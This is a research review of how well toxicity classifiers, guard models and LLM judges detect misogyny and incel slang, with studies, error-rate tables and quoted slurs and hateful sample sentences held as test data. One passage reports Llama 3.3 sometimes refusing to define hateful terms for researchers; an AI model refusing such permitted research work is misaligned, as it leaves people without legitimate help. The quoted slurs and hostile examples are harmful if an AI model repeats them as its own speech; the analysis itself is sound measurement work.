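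That matters for the prediction that replacing "women" with "foid" would lower a sentence's score by removing a familiar group name. If "women" adds little to the score, removing it would lower the score only slightly, so the effect may be weaker for misogyny than for antisemitism or homophobia. The comparison isn't conclusive, because "men" could raise scores about as much as "women" does.

### Coded words in hateful sentences

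A more direct test is to put a coded word into a plainly hostile sentence. Mendelsohn and colleagues did this in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) and found that sentences with dogwhistles received lower toxicity scores on average than the same sentences with plain group names.

Their sentence templates came from *HateCheck*, a test suite by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). Typical templates call a group disgusting or describe its members as human garbage, so the sentence is openly hostile whatever word fills the gap. The scores for severe toxicity and identity attack still fell, as the toxicity scores did. Scores also fell for racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms when the researchers analysed them separately.

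Results for slurs were less uniform. Sentences with the n-word almost always scored higher than the same sentences with "Black people", while a severe slur for Jews produced low scores. A classifier can evidently detect one slur and miss another, so its scores for familiar slurs don't reliably predict its score for "foid".

The study measured average scores rather than how many sentences fell below a threshold, so it doesn't give a miss rate. It also left out misogynist terms, and only one of the 340 dogwhistles in the researchers' glossary is misogynistic.

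Some of the low scores were also reasonable. One template says that a group is disgusting. When the group is "toilets", an incel word for women, the sentence becomes "Toilets are disgusting", and a classifier that gives it a low score will be right nearly every time. A low score for "Foids are disgusting" would be a clear error, because "foid" has no innocent meaning.

*HateCheck* itself reports a similar pattern. In December 2020, Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective's identity attack attribute on its sentences, with a threshold of 0.5. Perspective recognised 98.6% of the sentences that expressed open hatred of a named group, but only 66.0% of those that expressed hate with a slur. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the slurs may not explain the whole gap.

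These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because Perspective has changed since then and is about to close.

### From general hate to misogyny

In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, Gajewska (2026) asked how well a model that detects harmful language in general can detect misogyny. She collected 867 Facebook comments about a media controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer. In the final labels, 377 comments were misogynist, 44 stereotyped women without open hostility, and 446 were neutral.

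She trained two Polish language models, BERT and HerBERT, on comments from a dataset of harmful content that moderators had removed from Wykop.pl, a Polish social network. She then tested the models on Wykop comments not used in training and on the Facebook comments. She also tested two existing safety classifiers, HerBERT-Guard and Bielik-Guard, without further training. For comparison, she trained BERT and HerBERT on part of the misogyny dataset.

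The table gives her published F1 scores. The error rates are estimates calculated from those scores and her published accuracy. The estimates assume that the 174 comments in her misogyny test had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, and they count stereotyping as misogyny.

| Model | F1 on general harmful language | F1 on misogyny | Misogyny missed | Neutral comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
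| BERT, general training | 0.875 | 0.568 | 58% | 27% |
| HerBERT, general training | 0.830 | 0.507 | 28% | 66% |
| HerBERT-Guard | 0.749 | 0.686 | 51% | 10% |
| Bielik-Guard | 0.875 | 0.632 | 59% | 11% |
| BERT, misogyny training | – | 0.753 | 24% | 26% |
| HerBERT, misogyny training | – | 0.760 | 35% | 12% |

All four models without misogyny training did worse on misogyny than on general harmful language. Gajewska stresses that the two safety classifiers did better than the two models with general training, and their F1 scores were higher. But the safety classifiers apparently missed at least half of the misogynist comments while wrongly flagging few others, much as Perspective did on ToxiGen. A researcher who used either classifier to count the misogynist comments here would get far too low a figure.

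After training on the same 800 comments, BERT missed most of the misogyny, whereas HerBERT flagged most of the neutral comments. General training evidently doesn't bias every model in the same way, so researchers need to test each model before they can correct for its errors.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The website and the topic changed along with the type of hate, so misogyny may not be the only reason for the lower scores. The test set contained only about 85 misogynist or stereotyping comments, so each miss rate could easily be off by ten percentage points. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, labelled the comments, and an expert decided only the cases where they disagreed. When the expert independently labelled 100 comments, GPT-5.5 matched 79% of the expert's labels and Grok-4.3 matched 73%.

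Training directly on the misogyny data still raised both models' F1 to about 0.75. The comments were therefore feasible to classify, but general training had left out something the models could learn from a few hundred relevant examples.

### Newer systems and implicit misogyny

The audit by Hartmann and colleagues ended in August 2024, a month before the date of OpenAI's newer moderation model. Few studies have tested newer systems on implicit misogyny, and each has a gap.

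Crescenzi and colleagues, whose work on Italian comments came up earlier, also tested a small general language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,344 misogynist messages in English. It classified 96.6% of them correctly. Like the Italian test, this one contained no harmless messages, so a model that called everything misogynist would have scored 100%. Many of the messages were also fairly easy to classify because they contained slurs or openly sexist jokes.

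They then added dictionary definitions of slang to the prompt, including entries from Wiktionary's category for incel slang. The share of misogynist messages that the model recognised fell to 80.6%, so giving an LLM judge a glossary doesn't always help it recognise misogyny. The definitions may also have made the model less likely to flag harmless text, but the experiment can't show that. In Italian the share rose slightly, though the slang dictionary matched fewer than one comment in ten.

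*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested several moderation systems on 300 posts that each contained the n-word, an anti-gay slur or the b-word. Members of the groups concerned had labelled each slur as an insult or as reclaimed, friendly use. OpenAI's newer endpoint gave many of the insulting b-word posts hate scores near zero and low harassment scores. The b-word is well known, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain these misses. Perhaps the word is so common in friendly or joking use that it no longer raises the score much.

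(The paper also reports labels and written explanations from OpenAI's endpoint. The endpoint normally returns only flags and scores, so it's hard to know what to make of those results.)

Other evidence suggests results depend heavily on the system used. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o missed less gender-based violence than OpenAI's dedicated moderation model. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested a range of language models as moderators and concluded that they had limited ability to detect subtle hate speech and implicit gender bias.

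Guard models disagree with one another. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement among three of them using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama-Guard and those two. On part of the material, more than two thirds of Llama-Guard's verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, so an "unsafe" verdict can't be counted as misogyny without checking which category triggered it.

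Human experts also disagree about misogyny, which limits how precisely anyone can measure these errors. In *BiaSWE* (Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues, 2025), researchers and members of women's and anti-discrimination organisations labelled 450 posts from a Swedish forum, with two to four people reading each post. All the readers of a post called it misogynist in 139 cases (31%), and at least one did in 243 (54%). A classifier that flagged only those 139 posts would miss no misogynist posts if the label required all readers to agree, but it would miss 43% of them if one reader's judgement were enough.

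### Quotation, counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

The most systematic evidence on false positives is still *HateCheck*. Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 short test sentences, sorted into 29 types. They removed 173 after annotators disagreed about some of them, which left 3,728. Eleven of the types are harmless sentences that resemble hate. Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Its results on the harmless ones varied enormously by type:

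| Type of harmless sentence | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks nobody | 98.0% |
| Abuse of an individual, not as a member of a group | 84.6% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 84.1% |
| Reclaimed slur | 28.4% |
| Condemning a hateful statement that it refers to | 18.4% |
| Condemning a hateful statement that it quotes | 15.6% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | 3.8% |

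Perspective wrongly flagged more than four in five examples of counterspeech, which are replies that challenge hate. This supports the prediction that a classifier would flag the critic's objection to the word "foids".

The good results at the top of the table suggest that Perspective's identity attack attribute might give a low score to the despairing incel's post from the earlier examples. He insults only himself, and the attribute was fairly good at ignoring abuse that didn't target a protected group. The toxicity attribute would probably still give his post a high score. A researcher measuring misogyny with Perspective would therefore do better to use identity attack, although neither attribute distinguishes women from other groups.

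Later tests found the same types of error. Hartmann and colleagues examined 928 false positives from the five services they tested, and counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's errors. These are again shares of the errors, so they can't show whether the services had improved since 2020.

The newer systems in the test by Chance and Chang did badly on reclaimed slurs. For the three slurs combined, the systems' agreement with the community labels ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers designed it mainly for chatbot requests, and the test used social media posts.

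They also tried telling ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the scores it gave fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for insults. The instruction therefore worked largely like a higher threshold, since the model flagged fewer reclaimed slurs but became more likely to miss real insults. Specifying what a guard model should look for in a written policy may not make the model better at recognising it.

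Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the labels in this test for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and found that members of the same community often disagreed about them. (Despite its title, the study is unrelated to de Kock and colleagues' work on incel slang.) They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was only 0.21 for the b-word and 0.06 for the n-word, so no classifier could agree closely with every member of the group.

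### Do these false positives apply to incel slang?

The findings on reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use for themselves, apply only weakly to incel slang. Incels apply "foid" to women, so it has no obvious reclaimed use. The closest parallel is an incel who insults himself or other incels. As with a reclaimed slur, interpreting the insult requires knowing who is speaking, and the classifier lacks that information.

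The slurs in these tests are also among the best known in English, and the classifiers flag them because they have learned to associate them with hate. The classifiers are less likely to have learned that association for the less familiar "gymcel".

The harm also differs. When a platform removes a Black user's reclaimed slur, it silences someone the policy was meant to protect, whereas flagging an incel's gym advice doesn't do that kind of damage. But both are false positives, and they distort a count of misogynist texts equally.

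The findings on counterspeech and negation apply much more directly, because they don't depend on slang. The sentence "No woman deserves to die because she turned a man down" condemns incel violence in ordinary English. It closely resembles the negated sentences in *HateCheck*, and Perspective classified fewer than one in twenty of those correctly.

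## General classifiers applied to posts from incel communities

General classifiers give incel forums higher toxicity scores than ordinary forums. It is much less clear whether they judge individual posts correctly, because few researchers have compared their scores for manosphere posts with human judgements.

### Scores for whole communities

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues scored 28.8 million manosphere posts in *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web*, using Perspective's severe toxicity attribute, which is less sensitive to friendly swearing than its ordinary toxicity attribute. When Reddit banned r/Incels, posts in Reddit's incel forums averaged about 0.2, roughly the same as posts on the fringe network Gab. Posts on the successor site incels.is averaged about 0.3, close to the average for 4chan's politics board.

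The researchers also counted words from a misogyny lexicon that includes "stacy" and "betabux". Words from the lexicon were about as common on incels.is as on the incel forums on Reddit. The posts had become more toxic on average, but the listed words had not become more common. The lexicon does miss some misogyny, though, as it gave similar values to Reddit and to RooshV, a forum notorious for its misogyny.

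Average scores can rank forums correctly even when the classifier misses every coded post. In a hypothetical forum, 30 of every 100 posts contain plain insults and score 0.8. Another 20 express misogyny in coded words and score 0.1, the same as the 50 harmless posts. This forum would average 0.31, while an ordinary forum with five insulting posts in 100 would average about 0.14.

The average also doesn't show whom the posts attack. *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse* (Baes, Raszewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 10.3 million incel posts for five signs of dehumanizing language: negative evaluation, moral disgust, comparison to animals, denial of mind and denial of agency. Overall, terms for women appeared in slightly more dehumanizing contexts than terms for men, though none of the five signs showed a reliable difference by itself. The pattern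 was stable from 2018 to 2024.

This gap is surprisingly small for a community built on resentment of women. The main reason seems to be that incels also despise men, including themselves. Baes and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of metaphors on incels.is, in which 52% of the dehumanizing metaphors described women, 27% incels and 21% other men. If toxic posts have similar targets, a large part of an incel forum's toxicity score reflects contempt for men rather than misogyny.

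The method may also understate the gap. Some of the measures use general word lists that score how pleasant or unpleasant each word is. Words that aren't on the lists have no score, so a new insult used near a term for women would probably not count.

### Users before and after joining r/Incels

Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *The Radicalization Pipeline*, followed 195 active members of r/Incels over time. Each had written at least one post there and commented in at least five different months. The researchers collected 27,200 posts and 519,001 comments that these users wrote across Reddit before and after their first activity in r/Incels.

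They scored each text with Perspective and used HateBERT to label it as hate speech or not. HateBERT is a version of BERT trained further on comments from communities that Reddit had banned for hateful or abusive content. The table shows how the results changed after users joined. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if joining had no effect.

| | Average Perspective toxicity | Share labelled as hate speech by HateBERT |
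|---|---|---|
| **Posts** | Rose (p = 0.005) | Rose (p = 0.04) |
| **Comments** | Rose (p < 0.001) | Fell (p < 0.001) |

The future members already scored higher on both measures than a comparison group of other Reddit users. After they joined, Perspective rated their comments as more toxic than before, but HateBERT classified a smaller share of them as hateful.

### Why hateful comments might have fallen

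Bertani and colleagues suggest that members may express hate openly in their own posts and use subtler or coded language in discussions. If so, HateBERT failed to recognise hateful comments in those discussions.

Users may instead have picked up the community's slang without trying to hide anything, and HateBERT may have missed the hate expressed in it. But the same people presumably used the same slang in their posts, where HateBERT detected more hate. Posts might contain enough plain hostility to trigger the label anyway, though the study offers no evidence of this.

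Both explanations must also account for the rise in Perspective's scores. If members had replaced open hostility with coded words, Perspective should have had trouble with those words too, so the comments must have become ruder in some way that Perspective could detect.

The third possibility is that both classifiers were right, because they measure different things. If members insulted individuals more and groups less, toxicity would rise while hate speech fell. This explanation would fit comments especially well, since a comment usually replies to someone.

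It's hard to test this explanation without knowing what HateBERT's label meant. The extra training on banned communities doesn't teach the model to label anything, so a developer has to train it further on labelled examples. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) reports that HateBERT's creators did this with three datasets, OffensEval, AbusEval and HatEval, which, as their names suggest, cover offensive language, abuse and hate speech. Bertani and colleagues don't say which version they used. Their definition of Perspective's toxicity score is also close to the one that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give for severe toxicity, so it's not entirely clear which Perspective attribute Bertani's team used.

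The third explanation seems the most likely, since it doesn't require the classifiers to have made different mistakes in posts and comments. But it is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. After joining, members devoted a larger share of their comments to forums about social issues, where hateful comments were most common, which should have raised the overall share of hateful comments. In forums about parenting and technology, the share of hateful comments doubled or tripled. For the overall share to fall, comments must have become less hateful in other forums, unless the fall comes from how the researchers averaged across users and topics.

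The contrast between posts and comments may also be weaker than it looks, because the rise in hateful posts may not be reliable. The table makes four comparisons, so a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. The rise in hateful posts, with a p-value of 0.04, wouldn't meet that threshold, but the other three changes would, including the fall in hateful comments.

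Bertani and colleagues report no human check of the labels, but a fairly small one could help decide between the explanations. People who know incel slang could read a few hundred comments that HateBERT had labelled harmless, some from before users joined and some from after. If they found far more misogyny in the later comments, HateBERT was probably missing coded hostility. If they found equally little in both sets, the fall was probably real.

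### Incel words as a sign of future membership

Bertani and colleagues also tried to predict who would join r/Incels from what users wrote beforehand. They trained a model on equal numbers of future members and other users, using one type of information at a time. Linguistic features, such as the presence of words from Klein and Golbeck's lexicon, gave an F1 of 0.832, and the toxicity and sentiment of a user's own comments gave 0.827. Toxicity and sentiment had the higher AUC, at 0.904 compared with 0.875 for the linguistic features, so neither type was clearly better.

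Future members may not have been using incel slang already, because the lexicon also contains ordinary words such as "toilet" and "rice". Somebody who writes thousands of comments will probably use such words eventually. The 195 members wrote about 2,700 comments each over the whole period, while the comparison users contributed only about two each to the data. Unless the researchers adjusted for this difference, the word counts may partly reflect how much each person wrote.

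The model that combined all the information did better. Its precision was 0.913, meaning that 91.3% of the users it flagged had really joined, and its recall was 0.887, meaning that it flagged 88.7% of those who joined. But this precision depends on the equal group sizes. The full dataset had 195 members and 293,098 other users. At the same error rates, the model would correctly flag about 173 members and wrongly flag about 25,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of the users it flagged would be members.

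Even a classifier that perfectly predicted membership in incel communities wouldn't measure misogyny, because a lonely user asking for advice might later join one and a committed misogynist might never join.

### Polite hostility in a neighbouring community

Trott, Beckett and Paech (2020), in *Tuning out hate speech on Reddit*, came closer to a comparison with human judgement. They ran Perspective on all 2,861 comments in the ten top threads of r/MGTOW, the main Reddit forum of Men Going Their Own Way. Each comment was rated either not toxic or at one of five levels: "quiet", "low", "moderate", "loud" or "blaring". "Low" was the largest group, at 30%. Fewer than 10% were "loud" and 1% were "blaring". Reddit took a harsher view of the forum and restricted access to it in early 2020 by quarantining it.

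To understand the difference, Trott and colleagues coded the comments by Reddit's rules and by the Sense of Community Index, a measure of how strongly members feel they belong. They concluded that Perspective may be good for measuring the health of a community from the inside. They developed this idea in *Operationalising ‘toxicity’ in the manosphere* (2022) by distinguishing incivility, which members experience as harmful within the group, from toxicity, which can harm people outside it even when members are friendly to each other.

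This supports the prediction that a general classifier will underrate misogynist doctrine when people state it politely. Men who agree that women are worthless have little reason to be rude to one another. But the 2020 paper doesn't count the comments on which Perspective and the human coding disagreed, so it gives no miss rate. The quarantine doesn't provide one either, because Reddit judged the forum as a whole. The ten threads may also be unusually good-humoured because they were very popular.

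### Tweets about Amber Heard

Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, compared Perspective's scores with human labels for each text, though the texts didn't come from incels. They were the 5,000 most retweeted tweets that mentioned the actress Amber Heard's account between 2019 and 2021, after she had accused her former husband Johnny Depp of domestic violence. Two annotators sorted the tweets into explicit misogyny, implicit misogyny and neither, with fairly good agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74 to 0.87).

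| Human label | Share of tweets | Average Perspective toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit misogyny | 35.6% | 0.572 |
| Implicit misogyny | 30.3% | 0.493 |
| Other | 34.1% | 0.193 |

At the recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective flagged many of the explicit tweets and almost none from the "other" group. The implicit tweets scored across nearly the whole range, with more near the bottom than near the top. One that calmly thanked Heard for proving that nobody would ever take male victims seriously scored 0.28.

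The real gap between the scores for explicit and implicit misogyny is probably larger than the table suggests. Strathern and Pfeffer divided misogyny into 11 types, and a tweet could belong to several. The averages of 0.572 for explicit misogyny and 0.493 for implicit misogyny match the unweighted means of the averages for each type. A sarcastic tweet that also contained an open insult would therefore have raised the implicit average, even though the annotators had classed the tweet as explicit. Sarcasm and cynicism had the lowest average of any type, at 0.356.

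Still, some of the low scores may be correct. The annotators counted support for Depp as a "demonstration of power" and so as implicit misogyny. One example reports a "Justice for Johnny Depp" demonstration outside a film studio. Another says that Heard is the perpetrator and not the victim. Doubting one woman's account doesn't by itself meet the working definition of misogyny. The annotators also looked at linked pictures and videos, which Perspective had no access to.

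The near absence of false positives is also less impressive because the "other" group consisted of advertising, neutral tweets and messages supporting Heard. It probably contained few of the harmless texts that classifiers often mislabel, such as quoted abuse or self-directed insults.

### Classifiers trained on incel posts

Researchers have also built classifiers specifically for incel forums. In 2019, Jaki and colleagues reported about 95% accuracy at detecting misogynist, racist or homophobic posts on Incels.me, a forum that has since closed (cited in Demers and Forest, 2025, *Comparaison de méthodes pour la détection du discours des incels sur Reddit*).

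The high accuracy may partly reflect differences in style between the incel posts and the neutral texts. *On the Identification and Forecasting of Hate Speech in Inceldom* (Gajo, Muti and colleagues, 2023) describes the data as 50,000 messages from Incels.me and 50,000 neutral texts (40,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and 10,000 tweets). A model can easily tell a forum post from an encyclopedia article without detecting misogyny.

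Demers and Forest avoided this problem by taking all their texts from Reddit. They labelled a comment "incel" if it came from an incel forum and "non-incel" otherwise, so even gym advice from an incel forum was labelled "incel". Their best models reached an F1 of about 0.80 in testing, but they acknowledge that such a model may detect how a community talks rather than whether a comment is hateful. This labelling makes sense for tracking where banned users have gone, but it would be a poor way to count misogynist posts.

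Gajo and colleagues collected 5,203 English posts from incels.is and labelled each one as misogynist, racist, both or neither. Three experts first labelled the same 50 posts and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77. A single annotator then labelled the rest. By design, about half the posts contained at least one word from a list of typical incel terms.

They then trained two models on most of these labels and tested them on the rest. One was ordinary BERT, and the other was Incel BERT, which had first been trained on a million unlabelled posts from the forum. Such training can drastically change a model's associations. When Baes and colleagues used ordinary BERT to complete the sentence "Women deserve to be", it produced "happy" and "protected", while a version trained on incel posts produced "raped" and "killed".

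| F1 score | BERT | Incel BERT |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful posts | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Posts with a listed incel term | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Posts without one | 0.671 | 0.727 |
| Misogyny only | 0.804 | 0.803 |

Both models performed much worse on posts that contained none of the listed terms than on posts with incel vocabulary. After training on labelled examples, a model can use the slang to find hateful posts, and even ordinary BERT did not need extra pretraining on forum text to do so. This is consistent with the expectation that hostility in ordinary words will remain hard to detect after a classifier has learned the slang.

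The models must have recognised some harmless uses of the listed terms, rather than flagging every post that contained one. About 37% of the test posts were hateful. If half the test posts contained a listed term, flagging all of those would give an F1 of at most about 0.86 for the hateful posts, well below 0.934.

However, the list includes "whore" and "slut" as well as "foid" and "roastie". The familiar slurs would already have appeared in BERT's pretraining data, so the score of 0.934 doesn't show how well the model handled the coinages alone.

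For misogyny, the extra training made almost no difference to F1. Incel BERT found slightly more of the misogynist posts than BERT did (82.6% against 80.0%), but a smaller share of the posts it flagged were misogynist (78.2% against 80.8%). The overall improvement in the table seems to come mostly from racist posts.

Adding general hate speech datasets to the training didn't help much either. The best of them raised BERT's F1 for all hateful posts from 0.845 to 0.855, and every reported combination made Incel BERT worse. A few thousand labelled posts from the forum had apparently already taught the models most of what they could learn from the general datasets.

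Gajo and colleagues say that incel jargon causes models trained on other hate speech to miss incel hate, but they tested no model trained only on other hate speech. Their labelled posts are public, so other researchers could score them with Detoxify, or with Perspective until it closes, and count the errors separately for posts with new slurs, familiar slurs or neither.

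## How well language models understand incel slang

An LLM judge can't recognise misogyny in a sentence it doesn't understand. LLMs have an advantage over older classifiers because their training text is vast and probably includes some incel posts and many articles explaining them. In tests, models from 2024 recognised most incel words but often couldn't define them without help. There is less evidence on whether they judged whole posts correctly, and nobody seems to have published a test of the strongest 2026 models on incel slang.

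### Recognising the words

The largest test comes from de Kock and colleagues, whose paper is also the source of the gym advice quoted earlier. They collected 19.4 million posts from an incel forum and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They used a statistical method to pick 3,050 words from each forum that looked characteristic of its members. Specialists then judged which words were in-group language, accepting 1,401 of the incel candidates but only 399 of the Stormfront ones.

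Seven language models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mixtral families then sorted the same words. The shortest prompt gave only the word and a definition of in-group language. A fuller prompt named the forum and repeated the specialists' instructions, which include sample terms such as "foids" and "Becky". The researchers also tried adding one or ten posts that contained the word.

Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, did best, with an F1 of 80.0% for incel words and 64.4% for Stormfront words. The fuller prompt raised F1 by about ten points on both forums.

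The 80.0% is only about 17 points above the F1 of roughly 63% that a model would get by labelling every word as genuine, since nearly half the incel candidates were. Without the 570 incel words that contain familiar parts such as "cel" or "maxx", the best F1 fell to 71.0%, but labelling every word as genuine would then score only about 50%. The model's lead was therefore no smaller, so Llama evidently recognised many incel words that lack those parts.

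The same calculation gives about 23% for Stormfront, where genuine slang was much rarer among the candidates, so the lower F1 there doesn't show that the models were worse at recognizing white supremacist slang.

Most models were more likely to call a word slang when the prompt included example posts. They found more genuine terms but also wrongly accepted more ordinary words, so recall rose, precision fell, and F1 didn't consistently improve. De Kock and colleagues suspect the models were reacting to the prompt's statement that the posts came from an extremist forum. An LLM judge might react the same way if its prompt describes a text as incel writing.

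In another task, the models had to list all the slang in a post, and the researchers checked one known word per post. The overall scores were similar to those from the first task, but the answers matched for only 71% of the incel words. So whether a model treats a word as slang depends partly on how the researcher asks.

### Explaining the words

De Kock and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 to define 300 confirmed terms from each forum, and specialists graded the answers. For the incel forum, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the prompt neither named the forum nor gave an example, and 90.3% were correct when it named the forum and included ten posts. Including a single post improved accuracy only slightly.

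Ten posts brought the figure for Stormfront to 73.5%. Stormfront members use more acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from context. Incel words are easier because the sentences around them usually give some clue to their meaning.

Familiar word parts helped much less with defining terms than with recognizing them. Llama sometimes took "-cel" to mean that somebody excelled at something. Example posts could also mislead it. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts chosen for it were about real helicopters. In a few cases, Llama refused to define a term because the term was hateful, mostly when the prompt didn't explain the purpose of the research.

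One post in the dataset reads "the movie is about normies roping and mentalcels going ER". Normies are ordinary people, and a "mentalcel" is presumably an incel who blames his mental health for his failure with women. The post therefore describes a film about ordinary people killing themselves ("roping") and mentally ill incels carrying out massacres ("going ER").

Llama 3.3 translated this post as describing a film about average people who form romantic relationships and brainy loners who are in extreme distress or rage. It translated only "normies" correctly. A judge that interpreted the post this way would have no basis for flagging its reference to mass murder.

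Even a correct translation wouldn't settle whether the post is misogynist, because it describes a film whose plot a newspaper could also summarise. De Kock and colleagues measured whether models knew the words and didn't ask them to judge whether the posts were misogynist.

### Labelling whole incel posts

The closest test of how well language models understand incel slang used GPT-4, a model that is now outdated. In *Investigating the increase of violent speech in Incel communities*, Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024) had two people label 3,028 posts from incels.is as non-violent, explicitly violent or implicitly violent. The study's definition of violent language includes insults and contempt for groups, so it covers a lot of misogyny, but also racism and self-hatred.

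GPT-4's highest agreement was a kappa of 0.54 with the first annotator and 0.62 with the second. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.65, so GPT-4 came close to human level with the second annotator. These figures probably slightly overstate GPT-4's ability, because the researchers improved the prompt by studying its mistakes on the same posts, and the two best figures come from different settings.

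The study's preprint, *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024), describes how the prompt developed. The first version only described the categories. Matter and colleagues say that telling GPT-4 the posts came from an incel forum "significantly improved" the results, but they give no figure. Later versions asked GPT-4 to pay special attention to hate against women and to incel slang, and some listed "foid" and "ER" as examples. The researchers found GPT-4 very effective at spotting such terms, but they didn't report a comparison with and without the slang instructions, so the effect of those instructions is unknown.

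They did measure the effect of putting more posts into one request, which saves money:

| Posts per request | Explicitly violent | Implicitly violent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 14% |
| 50 | 21% | 9% |
| 200 | 16% | 2% |
| Average of the two annotators | 22% | 7% |

With 200 posts per request, GPT-4 labelled hardly any posts as implicitly violent. The researchers chose 50 posts per request because the results came closest to the human average. Two teams using the same model and instructions could therefore report very different amounts of implicit violence just because one sent more posts per request.

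The estimates for the whole forum also differ by more than chance can explain. The preprint reports that 15.7% of posts are violent, while the published paper, which covers a larger sample, reports 21.91%. Random variation would be small with tens of thousands of randomly chosen posts, so something in the sampling or labelling probably changed.

### Words with an innocent and a coded meaning

Unlike "foid", the words "toilets" and "rope" also have innocent meanings, so a model judging the text has to work out which meaning applies. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem using dogwhistles from Reddit and the US Congress. Hardly any of these were misogynist, so the results may not apply to incel slang.

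Several models first received 100 sentences, half of which contained a dogwhistle, without being told which terms to look for. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a dogwhistle was present in 85.0% of cases, but its accuracy was only 59.8% at naming the term and 54.6% at defining it. In many cases, models correctly said that a sentence contained a dogwhistle but then picked out some other provocative phrase. An LLM judge could likewise give a post the right label for the wrong reason, and its accuracy on that post would be a poor guide to how it would handle the next one. Crowd workers did worse than GPT-4 on all three questions, so comparing a judge's labels with those of untrained raters would be a weak check.

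The task was easier for the models when the prompt named the dogwhistle, gave its coded meaning and asked which of about ten sentences used it that way. The researchers repeated each request up to five times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. At best, 96.2% of the sentences GPT-4 labelled as coded were coded, although this strict procedure missed more of the coded sentences.

The method's precision was lower on a set of 100,000 passages. A hand check of 400 passages that GPT-4 had labelled as coded found that 85.3% of the labels were correct, or 89.4% if hostile meanings missing from the glossary also count. Most of the remaining errors were passages that referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. In one, a congresswoman warned that the campaign against terrorism might become a war against Islam.

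Models produce many more false alarms if they have to find unknown coded words on their own. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, gave several systems a fifth of a list of known dogwhistles and had them search social media posts for the rest. On Twitter, Llama 3.1 8B found 60% of the remaining terms that appeared there, but fewer than one in 100 of its suggestions were on the list. Some of the others may have been real dogwhistles missing from the list, but surely not most. The systems also tended to miss recent terms, and none found any of the emoji. Incels keep coining words and also use emoji, so it seems unwise to just tell a judge to watch out for coded language.

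*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports such over-flagging in a task on Italian words that can be either innocent or insulting to women. Llama 3.1 70B missed only 22 misogynist texts but wrongly flagged 581 others. One of these described a fried dessert with slightly sour cream, and the Italian word for "sour" can also describe a bad-tempered woman.

Researchers can test for this kind of error by using the same word in two sentences that need different labels. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* does this with slurs in mixed Hindi and English, and counts a pair as correct only if a system labels both sentences correctly. Two simple systems each had an accuracy of about 83%, but their pair scores differed by more than 12 percentage points. For incel slang, a pair could be "A foid will always lie to you" and "Calling women 'foids' is disgusting". A judge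 that reacts only to the slur would get one sentence right and fail the pair.

### Slang that teenagers share with incels

Judges also have to deal with incel words that have spread to people who aren't incels. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) collects 100 expressions used by people born from 2010 onwards, including "you're mogging", which can be praise in a computer game but can also be a way of excluding somebody of lower status.

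Four language models, 24 users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators answered questions about the expressions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers, on what an expression means, how its meaning changes with context, and how it could be harmful.

| Group | Meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11 to 14 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
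| Moderators | 72 | 45 | 38 |
| Claude | 68 | 56 | 42 |
| Parents | 68 | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini | 62 | 49 | 36 |
| Llama 3 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

The models interpreted most of the expressions correctly but identified fewer than half of the possible harms. They did about as well as the professional moderators, and three of the four models did better on context. If a research team checks its judge's labels against those of adults who don't know the slang, the judge and the adults may agree because they miss the same things.

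The young users' scores were near-perfect partly because the researchers marked all the answers against meanings that young users had confirmed. The models also answered general questions about isolated expressions, whereas a real message would usually offer more context. Claude's 42% therefore does not measure the share of harmful messages it would catch.

### Further training on forum posts

A developer can train a model further on posts from the community, a method known as domain adaptation, instead of explaining slang in a prompt. De Kock and colleagues tried this with XLM-T, a multilingual model for social media text that is much smaller than the chatbots. They trained it on about nine million unlabelled posts from each forum, then used labelled examples to teach it several classification tasks.

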